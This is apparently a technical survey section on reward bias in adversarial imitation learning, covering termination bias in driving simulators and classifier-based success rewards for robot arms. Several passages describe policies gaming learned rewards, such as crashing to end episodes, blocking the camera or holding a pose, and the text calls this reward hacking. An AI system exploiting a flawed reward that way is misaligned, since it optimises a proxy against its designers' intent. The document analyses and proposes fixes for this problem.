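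## Driving: when a learned reward makes a crash worthwhile

In most driving simulators a collision ends the episode, so the policy receives no further reward. If the learned reward for ordinary driving is negative, driving on lowers the total, and the policy can score higher by crashing. This can happen even where the discriminator has plenty of data and scores the crash itself correctly.

### How the end of an episode enters the total

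Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, each step counts 1 per cent less than the one before. A reward of r on every step forever adds up to r/(1 − γ) = 100r, while five steps add up to about 4.9r. Suppose a learner drives imperfectly and gets D = 0.3 on every step.

| Reward | Per step | Driving on for ever | Crashing after five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
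| log D | −1.20 | −120 | −5.9 |
| Logit | −0.85 | −85 | −4.2 |
| −log(1 − D) | 0.36 | 36 | 1.7 |

With log D as the reward, driving forever gives a total reward of about −120 and crashing after five steps gives about −6, so the policy with the highest total reward crashes as soon as it can. The logit reward gives the same ordering as long as the discriminator can tell the learner from the expert.

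This incentive remains even if the crash scores low, because the impact lasts only one step. Human demonstrations normally contain no collisions, so D at the moment of impact should be close to 0 once the policy has crashed a few times. But for the penalty for crashing to match the total penalty for driving on, log D in that step would have to be about −120, which means a D of about 10⁻⁵².

Better driving doesn't remove the incentive to crash either. A policy that matched the expert exactly would get D = 0.5. With log D as the reward, its total would be −69 if it drove on for ever and −3.4 if it crashed after five steps. Co-training reduces this incentive only slightly. If the policy then crashed on every fifth step, ordinary driving would fall from 100 to 80 per cent of its data, which would raise the ideal D for ordinary driving only from 0.5 to 0.56.

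With −log(1 − D), by contrast, the policy gains reward by surviving. That suits motorway driving, but not a task that should end, such as parking. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example in which the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal. Another policy reaches state 2, steps back to state 1, and then repeats the expert's route. The ideal D is 0.5 for the move from 1 to 2, two-thirds for the move to the goal and 0 for the step back. Using natural logarithms, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the detour 2.44. The step back correctly earns zero, but the detour still earns more because it repeats the rewarded move from 1 to 2.

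Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) generalise the argument in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*. They assume a perfect discriminator that gives a fixed reward for each expert action and none for any other. Looping just before the goal then yields a higher return than finishing whenever the discount factor γ is above 0.618, and nearly all values used in practice are far above that.

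The bias can also make a learned reward look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a policy on the simulated one-legged Hopper with an untrained discriminator, so that D was 0.5 everywhere and every step earned the same positive reward. The policy reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than behavioural cloning, without using any demonstrations. Hopper's episodes end when the robot falls, so a policy can earn more of this constant reward by staying upright, which is much of the task. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for imitation learning code, includes two tasks that expose this bias. Both have the same three states, but every true reward is +1 in the first and −1 in the second. An algorithm biased towards ending episodes early does well on the second and badly on the first.

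### Giving the ending a learned reward

The trouble comes from the zero that follows the end of an episode. Nobody learned that zero from the demonstrations, and it is attractive or unattractive only in comparison with the learned rewards around it. Kostrikov and colleagues replace it in their method, Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC):

1. When an episode ends in a terminal state, add a step into an artificial absorbing state, which the policy can never leave.
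2. Represent the absorbing state by an extra input set to 1, with all other inputs set to 0.
3. Add the same steps to any demonstration that ends in a terminal state.
4. Train the discriminator on these steps together with the ordinary ones.
5. Count the absorbing state's learned reward, r(s_a), as if it continued for ever.

The return from the last real step is then r(s_T, a_T) + γr(s_a)/(1 − γ) instead of r(s_T, a_T) alone. Kostrikov and colleagues let the critic learn this sum step by step, because inserting the formula directly made training much less stable.

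In the driving example, the human drivers never crash, so the absorbing state appears only among the negative examples. If its D falls to 0.01, log D is −4.6 on every step after a crash, and crashing after five steps gives a total reward of about −444 instead of −6. Driving on still gives −120, so it is now the better choice. The repair also works for tasks that should end. If the expert always finishes, the absorbing state appears in the expert data too, and finishing no longer means giving up all future reward.

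Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block quickly or push one block next to another. People wearing virtual-reality headsets supplied 600 demonstrations. With the reward −log(1 − D) and no absorbing state, the policy failed completely, while DAC learned the tasks quickly. AIRL's logit reward also needs the absorbing state. It is mostly negative early in training, because an untrained policy is easy to tell from an expert, so policies often learned to end the episode instead of imitating the expert.

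DAC has a weakness when an episode can end in several ways, because all endings lead to the same absorbing state. If the expert enters that state by reaching a goal, a policy that enters it through an accident receives the same learned reward there. Only the last real step distinguishes the two endings, and its reward is counted once, while the absorbing state's reward is counted forever.

Jena and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds, with 1,000 short demonstrations per task. In one task, the policy had to reach a goal without touching lava, and either event ended the episode. In another, opening any of four doors ended the episode, but only the red door counted as success. In a third, the policy had to open a red door and then a blue one, and opening the blue door ended the episode even if the red door was still closed. The table gives success rates over three training runs.

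| Reward | Goal near lava | Red door of four | Red door, then blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D | 85% | 93% | 83% |
| log D with D fixed at 0.5 | 65% | 38% | 0% |
| DAC | 76% | 26% | 70% |
| Logit | 97% | 97% | 91% |

DAC opened the right door about as often as chance. Jena and colleagues wrote their own version of it, with a different reinforcement learning algorithm from the original, so part of the shortfall may come from the implementation. In the third row, an agent given a constant penalty per step, with nothing learned from the expert, reached the goal near the lava in 65 per cent of runs because reaching the goal was one way to stop the penalties.

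The logit did best in all three tasks. Jena and colleagues call it a neutral reward because it can be positive or negative, and they prove that it removes both biases under a perfect discriminator that gives +R for expert actions and −R for all others. A looping policy loses on each wrong step what it gains on the next right one, and a policy that stops early misses out on positive rewards. But the proof assumes that the policy can take the expert's action whenever doing so would increase its reward. A policy early in training that gets −R on every step receives a total of −R if it ends the episode at once and −R/(1 − γ) if it continues, so it still does better by ending the episode. In a grid world, such a policy soon finds some right actions. It is less likely to do so in traffic, because it has to imitate continuous steering and acceleration among dozens of other road users.

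### When a better discriminator weakens the deterrent

Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, when they trained one policy to control all the cars, cyclists and pedestrians in a scene. They used AIRL with the logit as the reward, and removed vehicles that collided or drove off the road. The discriminator usually distinguished simulated from recorded behaviour correctly, so the average logit was negative. This often led vehicles to end their episodes as fast as possible.

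An earlier version of their method added 5 to every reward. How much this helps depends on the discriminator's accuracy. The table shows the value of driving on forever for three illustrative values of D, using their discount factor of 0.95.

| D on the policy's driving | Logit | Logit + 5 | Value of driving on for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.41 | 4.59 | 92 |
| 0.01 | −4.60 | 0.40 | 8 |
| 0.001 | −6.91 | −1.91 | −38 |

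A discriminator that separates the two sources more sharply gives the policy lower rewards. The policy then loses less reward by colliding or leaving the road, and in the last row it gains reward by doing so. An engineer who improves only the discriminator, for instance with a larger network, can therefore make the driving less safe.

Konstantinidis and colleagues replace the constant with an offset that they recompute in every training epoch n:

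c(n) = r_target − r_mean(n).

Here r_mean(n) is the average logit on the policy's current driving, and r_target is the desired average. If the discriminator improves and the logits fall, the offset rises by the same amount. The differences in reward between actions stay the same.

The offset works like a penalty for crashing. If an episode ends after T steps, adding c to the reward at each step adds c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) to the discounted return. This equals c/(1 − γ), a constant the policy can't affect, minus γᵀ·c/(1 − γ). The offset therefore has the same effect as a penalty of c/(1 − γ) when the episode ends. With γ = 0.95, the old offset of 5 is a penalty of 100. This equivalence is exact only for episodes without a time limit, but it shows that the designers are adding their own safety preference, which the discriminator did not learn from human driving.

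They measured the effect by training an older model, GraphAIRL, with each kind of offset, using seven random seeds. The data were drone recordings of junctions, roundabouts and merging lanes from two collections, DeepScenario and INTERACTION. The table gives the share of vehicles involved in each event during ten simulated seconds.

| Test | Event | Fixed offset | Adaptive offset |
|---|---|---|---|
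| DeepScenario | Collision with a vehicle | 1.09% | 0.67% |
| DeepScenario | Collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | 0.79% | 0.42% |
| DeepScenario | Leaving the road | 0.70% | 0.61% |
| INTERACTION | Collision | 1.38% | 0.70% |
| INTERACTION | Leaving the road | 0.36% | 0.30% |
| Trained on DeepScenario, tested on INTERACTION | Collision | 5.54% | 3.24% |
| Trained on DeepScenario, tested on INTERACTION | Leaving the road | 4.12% | 3.89% |

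Collisions fell by roughly 40 to 50 per cent in every test, though the spread between seeds was large. The effect on leaving the road was smaller. Since only the offset changed, this is good evidence that the incentive to survive had been too weak. It doesn't show that the learned reward favoured crashing over driving on, because a small positive reward for driving on would also do too little to deter crashes.

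The adaptive offset made final positions less accurate on INTERACTION, where the average distance between a simulated vehicle's final position and the real one rose from 8.5 to 9.1 metres. Konstantinidis and colleagues also tried target rewards from 1 to 39 with their own newer model. Higher targets made driving more robust, and at first they also brought vehicles closer to their real positions. Above some target (9 on DeepScenario), the position error rose again as the policy began to prioritise survival over realism. They chose 9 for DeepScenario and 33 for the other data set, so the adaptive offset still needs a setting chosen by hand.

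### Does adversarial imitation crash more or less than cloning?

Published comparisons with behavioural cloning have had opposite results. *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (Kuefler, Morton and colleagues, 2017) applied GAIL to recordings from two Californian motorways. In each simulation, the policy controlled one car for ten seconds while the other cars followed their recorded paths. Across 1,000 test scenes, each simulated 20 times, the GAIL policies collided and left the road less often than the cloned ones. Only the GAIL policies and a hand-coded controller stayed on the road for extended stretches. The cloned policies were more accurate for about the first two seconds, but then their errors built up.

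Two features of this set-up helped the policy to survive. First, the reward, −log(1 − D), was always positive, and the episode ended if the car collided, left the road or drove backwards. A policy that crashed therefore lost all its future rewards, whatever the discriminator had learned about roads. Second, three of the 51 inputs were flags that switched to 1 in a collision, off the road or in reverse. The policy's crashes gave the discriminator examples with a flag on, which human driving should almost never produce, so a crash was easy to recognise. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a policy on a constant reward for Hopper, but Kuefler and colleagues did not do this for driving, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the survival bonus.

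Konstantinidis and colleagues found a similar advantage with a different reward. They trained the same network separately by cloning and by AIRL with the adaptive offset. On DeepScenario, the cloned policy collided with other vehicles in 14.7 per cent of cases and left the road in 10.5 per cent. The AIRL policy collided in 0.4 per cent and left the road in 0.6 per cent.

*Human-Like Autonomous Driving on Dense Traffic* (Yildirim and Fallah, 2023) found the opposite on recordings of German motorways. It reports averages without stating how many runs each covers, so only the comparison between methods is meaningful.

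| | Collisions | Speed (km/h) | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | – | 104 | 0.17 |
| Cloning | 11.43 | 103 | 8 |
| Cloning with a mixture of outputs | 10.57 | 104 | 3 |
| GAIL | 34.67 | 123 | 26 |
| GAIL with a collision penalty | 30.35 | 91 | 22 |

GAIL collided three times as often as cloning, although its reward was again −log(1 − D). Differences in the traffic may explain much of the conflict with the 2017 study. In that study, the policy took over an existing car, which already had a gap around it, and recorded cars behind it could brake in an emergency. Yildirim and Fallah added a vehicle to traffic that was already dense, and the other cars could not react at all. They name this as the main reason for the collisions. It would cause far more collisions for the GAIL policy, which drove fast and changed lanes often, than for the cloned policy, which kept pace with the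 traffic. Part of GAIL's collision count may therefore reflect the simulator.

The simulator doesn't explain why GAIL drove at 123 km/h. A reward that keeps rising beyond the expert's typical speed would produce this, as in the running robot example. So would unstable training, which Yildirim and Fallah suspect. Measuring the learned reward at different speeds would have helped to decide between the two, but they did not do so.

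Replayed traffic also affected the earlier result. The hand-coded controller in the 2017 study should never cause a collision, yet it collided about as often as the best GAIL policy. Kuefler and colleagues suggest that the other cars' limited reactions were responsible. Time spent off the road is a more trustworthy measure in that study, since the policy can stay on the road without other cars reacting to it.

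### Hand-written penalties

Engineers can also write a penalty for collisions into the reward themselves. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) did this in *Imitation Is Not Enough* at Waymo, a self-driving car company, using over 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco. Their method, BC-SAC, has no discriminator. It combines behavioural cloning with reinforcement learning on a simple reward, which is zero in normal driving and negative when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge. They compared it with cloning alone, with reinforcement learning alone on the same reward (SAC), and with MGAIL, a version of GAIL that trains the policy directly through a mathematical model of the vehicle's motion.

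The table shows the results after training on the hardest tenth of the data. A failure is a ten-second segment in which the car collides or leaves the road at least once, and progress is the distance covered relative to the human driver.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Progress, all segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
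| SAC | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, BC-SAC failed 38 per cent less often than MGAIL. Across all segments, MGAIL did slightly better and covered more distance. The explicit reward therefore helped most where human examples were scarce, as Lu and colleagues intended.

Lu and colleagues also sorted a sample of 40 failures from each method by type. MGAIL had 16 clipping collisions, in which the side of the moving car hits an object, while BC-SAC had 8. MGAIL also left the road 8 times, compared with 2 for BC-SAC. Ordinary at-fault collisions were about equal, with 8 for MGAIL and 7 for BC-SAC. They suggest that MGAIL has no explicit penalty for collisions and is therefore insensitive to small ones during otherwise realistic driving.

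This comparison can't confirm their explanation, because BC-SAC differs from MGAIL in its imitation method and learning algorithm as well as in the penalty. A cleaner test adds penalties to an adversarial method and changes nothing else. *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior* (Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) did this with Reward Augmented Imitation Learning (RAIL). RAIL starts from PS-GAIL, in which many cars share one policy, and subtracts penalties from the reward: R for a collision or for driving more than 10 centimetres off the road, and R/2 for braking harder than 3 m/s². In a second version, the road and braking penalties increase gradually, starting half a metre inside the road's edge and at 2 m/s² of braking.

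When the policy controlled 100 cars for 20 seconds, both versions collided, left the road and braked hard less often than PS-GAIL. They also stayed closer to the recorded cars' speeds and positions, and reproduced human lane changes and following distances better, although no penalty applied to these. This may be because a car that leaves the road or hits another stops driving like a human for the rest of the simulation. Bhattacharyya and colleagues trained three policies for each setting and kept the best, so the results don't show how reliably the penalties work.

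A search over penalties up to 5,000 led to R = 2,000 for the abrupt version and 1,000 for the gradual one. In *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020) describe a learned reward from the same project, rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If they added the penalties after this rescaling, one collision outweighed any total the learned reward could reach in a 200-step episode.

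### Three causes that look alike

At least three faults would make a policy trained on an adversarial reward crash more often, and they need different repairs. A collision count alone isn't enough to tell which fault is responsible.

| Cause | Reward at the crash | Suitable repair |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving earns too little | Low, as it should be | An offset or a learned reward for the ending |
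| Small collisions look like normal driving | Close to that of normal driving | A penalty for contact, or inputs that reveal it |
| No data near the crash | Could be anything | Negatives from those states |

The evidence is strongest for the first. Kostrikov and colleagues changed only how episode endings were handled, Konstantinidis and colleagues changed only the offset, and behaviour improved in both cases. Constant rewards, which don't depend on the discriminator's output, produce the same bias on Hopper and in the grid worlds.

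It is reasonable to suspect that the discriminator is insensitive to small collisions, but this hypothesis has less support. A gap of 5 centimetres and an overlap of 5 centimetres are almost the same input, so a real network has to change its output sharply between them, and a gradient penalty makes that harder. An ideal discriminator would still separate them, because once the policy clips other cars in training and human drivers do not, the density ratio for clipping is zero, and so is D. The failure types at Waymo and RAIL's success both fit this hypothesis. But a large enough penalty for crashing reduces crashes whatever their cause, so neither result shows that insensitivity is the cause.

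None of these driving studies measured the reward in states that neither the human drivers nor the policy had visited, so none can show that reward values the data left undetermined caused a crash. Any gap in the data is more likely to lie in behaviour that leads up to a crash and that the policy has not tried yet, such as driving at 123 km/h, than in the crash itself. Yildirim and Fallah argue that the discriminator may misjudge collisions because no demonstration contains one, but the policy crashes often in early training, and a discriminator trained alongside it gets those crashes as negative examples.

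Three more measurements during training would separate the causes: the average reward for ordinary driving, the reward in the last steps before each crash, and the number of similar states the discriminator had already seen.

### Whether the learned reward still has to be right

A penalty based on distances has an advantage over a discriminator because its value is known in every state, including states that no data set covers. If the penalty is large enough, the learned reward at the moment of impact hardly matters. But the size needed depends on the learned reward, so a penalty tuned for one discriminator can be too small for a more accurate one. With a reward of log D, D = 0.3 and γ = 0.99, the penalty for crashing has to exceed about 119 to make driving on the better choice. If the discriminator improves and D falls to 0.05, the penalty has to exceed about 297.

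The learned reward also still determines any behavior that the penalty doesn't cover. When Yildirim and Fallah penalized their GAIL policy for collisions, collisions fell only from 34.67 to 30.35. The policy learned to coast on empty stretches of road, which postponed its encounters with other cars, and its average speed dropped to 91 km/h, well below that of the traffic. In the Waymo sample, BC-SAC had 7 collisions after moving into a wrong lane or merging badly, while MGAIL had none. Other vehicles ran into BC-SAC 15 times, compared with 6 for MGAIL. Lu and colleagues note that BC-SAC's reward did not include traffic rules, and that the replayed vehicles could not respond when the car departed from its recorded path.

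Penalties can even discourage the right action. RAIL penalizes hard braking half as much as a collision, although careful drivers sometimes brake hard to avoid one. Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2019) prove that, under ideal conditions, a policy trained with penalties can still match human drivers exactly, provided those drivers never do anything that is penalized. Where they do, the policy can't learn that part of their behaviour. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, a survey by Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), still lists building safety constraints into reward learning itself as future work.

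## Robots rewarded by a classifier of success

The hand-written penalties for driving work because a simulator can compute the distance between any two cars. A robot arm that drapes a cloth over a box often has only a camera, and a formula that recognises a well-draped cloth in an image is hard to write. Photographing the finished job is much easier. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (2021) calls this setting example-based control, in which the user supplies a collection of states where the task has succeeded, without showing how to reach them.

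In the most common version, a classifier learns to tell these success examples from other states. The robot's reward is the classifier's estimated probability of success, or a function of it such as the logarithm, so the reward rises as the scene looks more like the finished task.

### How a policy fools a frozen classifier

The classifier also needs examples of failure. The simplest approach is to collect some in advance, train the classifier once and freeze it. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) explain in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* why this tends to fail. The policy can reach states unlike any in the training set, some of which the classifier wrongly labels as successes, and reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever behaviour led there. They argue that an engineer can prevent this only by supplying failures that cover the whole state space.

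Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, give examples of such errors. Their frozen models predicted a graded reward from simulated camera images. In a lifting task, the arm dropped the object and moved its gripper out of the camera's view, and the predicted reward stayed high. In a stacking task, the arm blocked the camera's view of all the objects. A two-legged walker held a walking pose without moving. All three behaviours are reward hacking, though none is harmful in itself.

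### VICE: every visited state becomes a negative

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) proposed VICE, which keeps training the classifier while the robot learns. VICE uses the GAIL loop with success states in place of full demonstrations. Every state the policy visits becomes a negative example, and the classifier's logit is the reward. If the robot finds that blocking the camera scores well, images of a blocked camera become negative examples and their score falls.

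Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a frozen classifier on three simulated tasks, with five trials each. In Maze, a point had to move through a small maze seen from above. In Ant, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a spot 3 metres away. In Pusher, an arm had to push a cylinder to a target. They trained the frozen classifier on the same kind of success examples as VICE (1,000, 500 and 10,000 for the three tasks) and an equal number of negatives from a policy that acted at random. For reference, they also trained a policy on the true outcome, with a reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the final distance to the goal, with the spread in brackets.

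| Task | Frozen classifier | VICE | True outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.35 (0.29) | 0.20 (0.19) | 0.11 (0.01) |
| Ant | 2.71 (0.75) | 0.64 (0.32) | 1.61 (1.35) |
| Pusher | 0.25 (0.01) | 0.09 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.03) |

These results are for what Fu and colleagues call the ALL query, where the policy's goal is to be in a success state at every step. VICE also beat the frozen classifier on every task with the ANY query, which requires only one success per episode.

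On Ant and Pusher, this is strong evidence that a classifier trained once against random behaviour makes a poor reward. On Maze, the gap is smaller than the spread between trials. The experiment doesn't show how the frozen classifier failed, because Fu and colleagues report that the robots missed their goals, but not the classifier's scores where they ended up. An ant that finishes 2.71 metres from a goal that was 3 metres away has made hardly any progress. A false peak in the reward could cause that, but so could a classifier that gives almost the same low score everywhere outside the success examples. Under the ANY query, the ant finished an average of 3.93 metres from the goal, further away than it started. That looks more like a false peak, though aimless wandering could also produce it.

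VICE did better on Ant and Pusher than the true outcome (last column of the table), which has no errors to exploit but gives no reward until the robot reaches the goal. Part of VICE's advantage over the frozen classifier may therefore come from a reward that increases as the robot nears the goal. The experiment also didn't separate the effect of retraining from the effect of better negatives, and a frozen classifier trained on more varied failures might have done better. The earlier tests with AMP suggest that better negatives may not be enough. Mu and colleagues froze a discriminator after full adversarial training, so it had seen a whole run of policy behaviour, and it still failed with a new policy.

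### Asking a person about the highest scores

VICE never receives new positive examples, so its success depends on the ones it starts with. Singh and colleagues had the robot ask a user for labels at fixed intervals. Each time, the robot shows the user the state with the highest success score since the last question, and the user labels it as a success or a failure. They had first tried the usual strategy of asking about the states where the classifier was least certain, but it did not work well. The policy is trained to reach states with high scores, so the errors that matter are failures with high scores, and asking about the top-scoring state is the most direct way to find them.

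They tested four versions on a real robot arm, with 80 success images per task and 25 to 75 questions per run. The table shows success rates over ten trials.

| Task | Frozen classifier | Questions only | VICE only | VICE and questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

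The frozen classifier failed completely, and VICE alone also failed to push the mug. Retraining on the robot's own behaviour removes false successes, but it can't teach the classifier to recognise real successes that look different from the original 80 images. Luck could have affected the results a lot, since they come from ten trials of one trained policy, but the combination also did better in simulation, with five runs per task, most clearly on door opening and picking up a ball.

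### When the robot's successes count as failures

VICE labels every state the policy visits as a negative, including successes. An ideal classifier would still score successes well above failures. Suppose that half of the policy's states are successes that look exactly like the examples. Such a state is twice as common among the examples as in the policy's data, so its ideal D is 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67, while a failure gets 0. Even if every state the policy visits is a success, D falls only to 0.5.

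Real networks have more ways to separate the two sets. As the robot improves, its behaviour differs less from the examples in useful ways, and the classifier can start to rely on irrelevant differences such as lighting. It then gives good behaviour low scores. Xu and Denil observed this with GAIL in a simulated lifting task. The discriminator continued to accept the demonstrations it was trained on but gradually rejected demonstrations outside its training set.

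Their repair, positive-unlabelled learning, treats the policy's states as an unsorted mixture in which a share η are successes. Write C₁ for the average loss from calling a set of states successes and C₀ for the average loss from calling them failures. The classifier minimises

η·C₁(examples) + max(−β, C₀(policy) − η·C₀(examples)).

The second part estimates the loss on genuine failures. It starts with the loss from labeling all the policy's states as failures, then subtracts the part due to successes, estimated from the examples. A real loss can't be negative, so once the estimate falls below a small allowance β, the algorithm reverses the update that was pushing the policy's scores down.

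For instance, if the examples score D = 0.99, the loss for labeling them failures is −log 0.01 = 4.6. With η = 0.5, and ignoring β, the average loss for labeling the policy's states failures must then be at least 2.3, so the classifier can't reject everything the robot does. The loss meets this minimum if half of the policy's states also score 0.99.

Xu and Denil compared this method with GAIL over five runs per task. They used full demonstrations, but the labelling problem is the same.

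- **Walking:** every version came close to the expert.
- **Lifting:** GAIL failed without heavy regularization. The new method learned faster than the regularized version and came close to the expert.
- **Stacking:** the new method did not reach the expert's level, but it beat GAIL by a wide margin. GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after about 10 million steps.

The method also brings back some of the risk that VICE removes. The true share of successes starts near zero and rises, but Xu and Denil kept η fixed. If η is too high, the classifier has to accept some failures, and nothing in the formula determines which ones. In their lifting tests, the classifier accepted nearly everything when η was high and rejected nearly everything when it was low. At 0.5 it sorted unseen successes and failures correctly, but they had to find that value by trial and error.

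They also used the method to protect the frozen reward models that their policies had exploited. The positive examples were the states on which the reward model had trained, and the policy's states were again unlabelled. The robot received the predicted reward if the classifier put the probability that the state resembled the training data at 0.5 or higher, and zero otherwise. This cut off the reward as soon as the gripper left the camera's view. On the lifting task, the protected reward did about as well as the true one. A common alternative, taking the lowest prediction from several reward models, failed on the walking task because none of the models was reliable in the unfamiliar states.

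### Correct rewards that still mislead

A robot can learn the wrong behaviour even from a classifier that is right about every state. *Learning from Guided Play* (Ablett, Chan and Kelly, 2023) shows this with a six-state model of stacking one block on another. In the demonstration, the robot reaches the first block, grasps it, lifts it and moves it above the second block. In a shortcut, the robot moves its empty gripper straight to the second block. A perfect discriminator gives +1 for each demonstrated state–action pair and −1 for any other, and an episode lasts five steps.

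The totals in the table follow from these rules. The middle column shows what would happen if the only success example were the final state, "gripper above the second block", and the robot received +1 there and −1 elsewhere.

| Behaviour | Reward from the full demonstration | Reward from the final state only | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the task | 5 | −3 | 1 |
| Take the shortcut and stay there | 3 | 3 | −1 |
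| Reach the block, knock it away, start again | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| Grasp the block, drop it, start again | −1 | −5 | −5 |

With the full demonstration, completing the task earns the most reward. But early in training the learner drops the block, and these failed attempts score lower than the shortcut. In Ablett and colleagues' run, the learner settled on the shortcut after trying it once and failing twice at the real task. They call this a deceptive reward. More data about the visited states would not help, because the discriminator already scores them correctly. The learner has to practise the difficult part long enough to get it right.

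With only the final state as an example, the shortcut beats even perfect execution because it gets there sooner. That result depends on the toy's states not recording whether the first block has come along, which a camera image would normally show. Still, examples of finished work give no credit for the steps in between, and *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples* (Ablett, Chan and colleagues, 2024) also concludes that the problem is worse in example-based control.

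A policy trained with DAC on a simulated robot arm likewise learned to reach for the second block and never picked up the first. The 2023 paper's remedy was to have the robot also practise simpler tasks, such as reaching and lifting, each with its own demonstrations, discriminator and policy. All the policies learn from the shared experience, so the stacking policy's training data includes what happens after a successful grasp. This method clearly outperformed DAC on all four main tasks.

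The 2024 version replaces demonstrations of the simpler tasks with success examples and drops the classifier. Success examples get a reward of 1 and the robot's own states get 0. This removes one source of error in unfamiliar states, but the critic, which predicts future reward, can still be wrong about them. In tests without a safeguard, the critic valued some states above success, including gripping both blocks at once and nearly inserting the wrong block, and the policy learned to reach those states instead of completing the task. Ablett and colleagues then penalized critic estimates that exceeded the average value of the success examples. With this penalty, a real robot arm learned to open a drawer in about 100 minutes and a door in about 200.

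Ablett and colleagues also report behaviour that they say would almost certainly damage real equipment. With an older simulated hand whose fingers could jump to any position, policies solved a hammering task by throwing the hammer and a door task by hitting the handle without grasping it. Because the final states were successes, a classifier that looks only at final states would not penalise this behaviour.

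### MURAL: an even chance for the unknown

Early in training, an ordinary classifier can separate the success examples from the robot's states so sharply that everything the robot does scores almost zero. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *MURAL*, wanted a classifier that remains undecided about states it has little data on, so that the robot has a reason to go and look. They use a technique called conditional normalized maximum likelihood. To score a state:

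1. Add the state to the data with the label "success", retrain the classifier, and note the probability p₁ it now gives to success.
2. Add the state with the label "failure" instead, retrain, and note the probability p₀ it now gives to failure.
3. Set the reward to p₁/(p₁ + p₀).

If the data contains many similar states, the classifier can't easily fit the wrong label, so one of the two probabilities stays low. If it contains none, the classifier can easily fit either label, so both probabilities are close to 1 and the reward is close to 0.5.

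Li and colleagues prove an exact formula for the case where the classifier treats every state separately. If a state appears G times among the success examples and N times among the robot's visits, retraining gives p₁ = (G + 1)/(G + N + 1) and p₀ = (N + 1)/(G + N + 1), so the reward is (G + 1)/(G + N + 2).

| State | G | N | Ordinary classifier | MURAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never seen | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.50 |
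| Visited once | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Visited eight times | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Success example, never visited | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Success example, visited ten times | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The cellar in the four-room example, whose score was undefined, now scores 0.5. The last row shows a limit of the method, because a success state that the robot visits as often as it appears in the examples scores no higher than an unseen state. Real networks share information between similar states, so an unseen state that resembles the success examples scores higher than one that resembles familiar failures. This directs exploration toward states that resemble success.

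Retraining a network twice for every state would take far too long. MURAL therefore first trains the network on many such relabelling problems, so that a single training step approximates the result of full retraining. Without this preparation, the single step worked much worse.

MURAL learned faster than VICE on seven simulated tasks (two mazes, three arm tasks, a walking ant and a robot hand) and usually ended with better performance. It also beat VICE combined with a separate novelty bonus, so its advantage didn't come only from visiting more places. In one test, VICE rewarded straight-line closeness to the goal and its robot got stuck, while MURAL's robot found a way around after exploring about 70 per cent of the state space.

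Giving unfamiliar states a high score is known as optimism under uncertainty. It suits a simulator, where a reset undoes any damage, and Li and colleagues tested MURAL only in simulation. On a real robot, it gives a bonus for the first visit to every unknown state, whether that is an unexplored corner or the top of a staircase. By the formula, the bottom of the stairs still scores 0.33 after the robot has fallen down them once, more than three times the score of a room it has visited eight times. Methods that learn from stored data usually do the opposite and lower the reward where it is uncertain.

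The danger of this optimism depends on how much reward the robot loses by entering a harmful state. MURAL's reward is always positive, so if a fall ends the episode, the robot loses all later reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying forever in a room with a reward of 0.10 per step is worth about 10 in total, while entering an unvisited state and falling there is worth 0.5. Optimism is most dangerous when the harm doesn't end the episode, as with a scratched table or a crushed object, and when the robot can cause it in many different ways, because each new way starts with a reward of 0.5. In those cases, a fence, a force limit or a person who can stop the arm has to prevent the harm, because the reward discourages it only after the robot has caused it.

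### What robot builders do now

*SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a software package for training real robots, offers both a frozen classifier and VICE. Other systems use one or the other. Hu, Rovinsky and colleagues (2023) used VICE in *REBOOT* to teach a four-fingered robot hand to turn objects, with 400 success images per task. They found VICE unstable on images unless they smoothed the classifier by training it on blends of positive and negative images and adding a gradient penalty. The hand eventually succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts with a three-pronged object.

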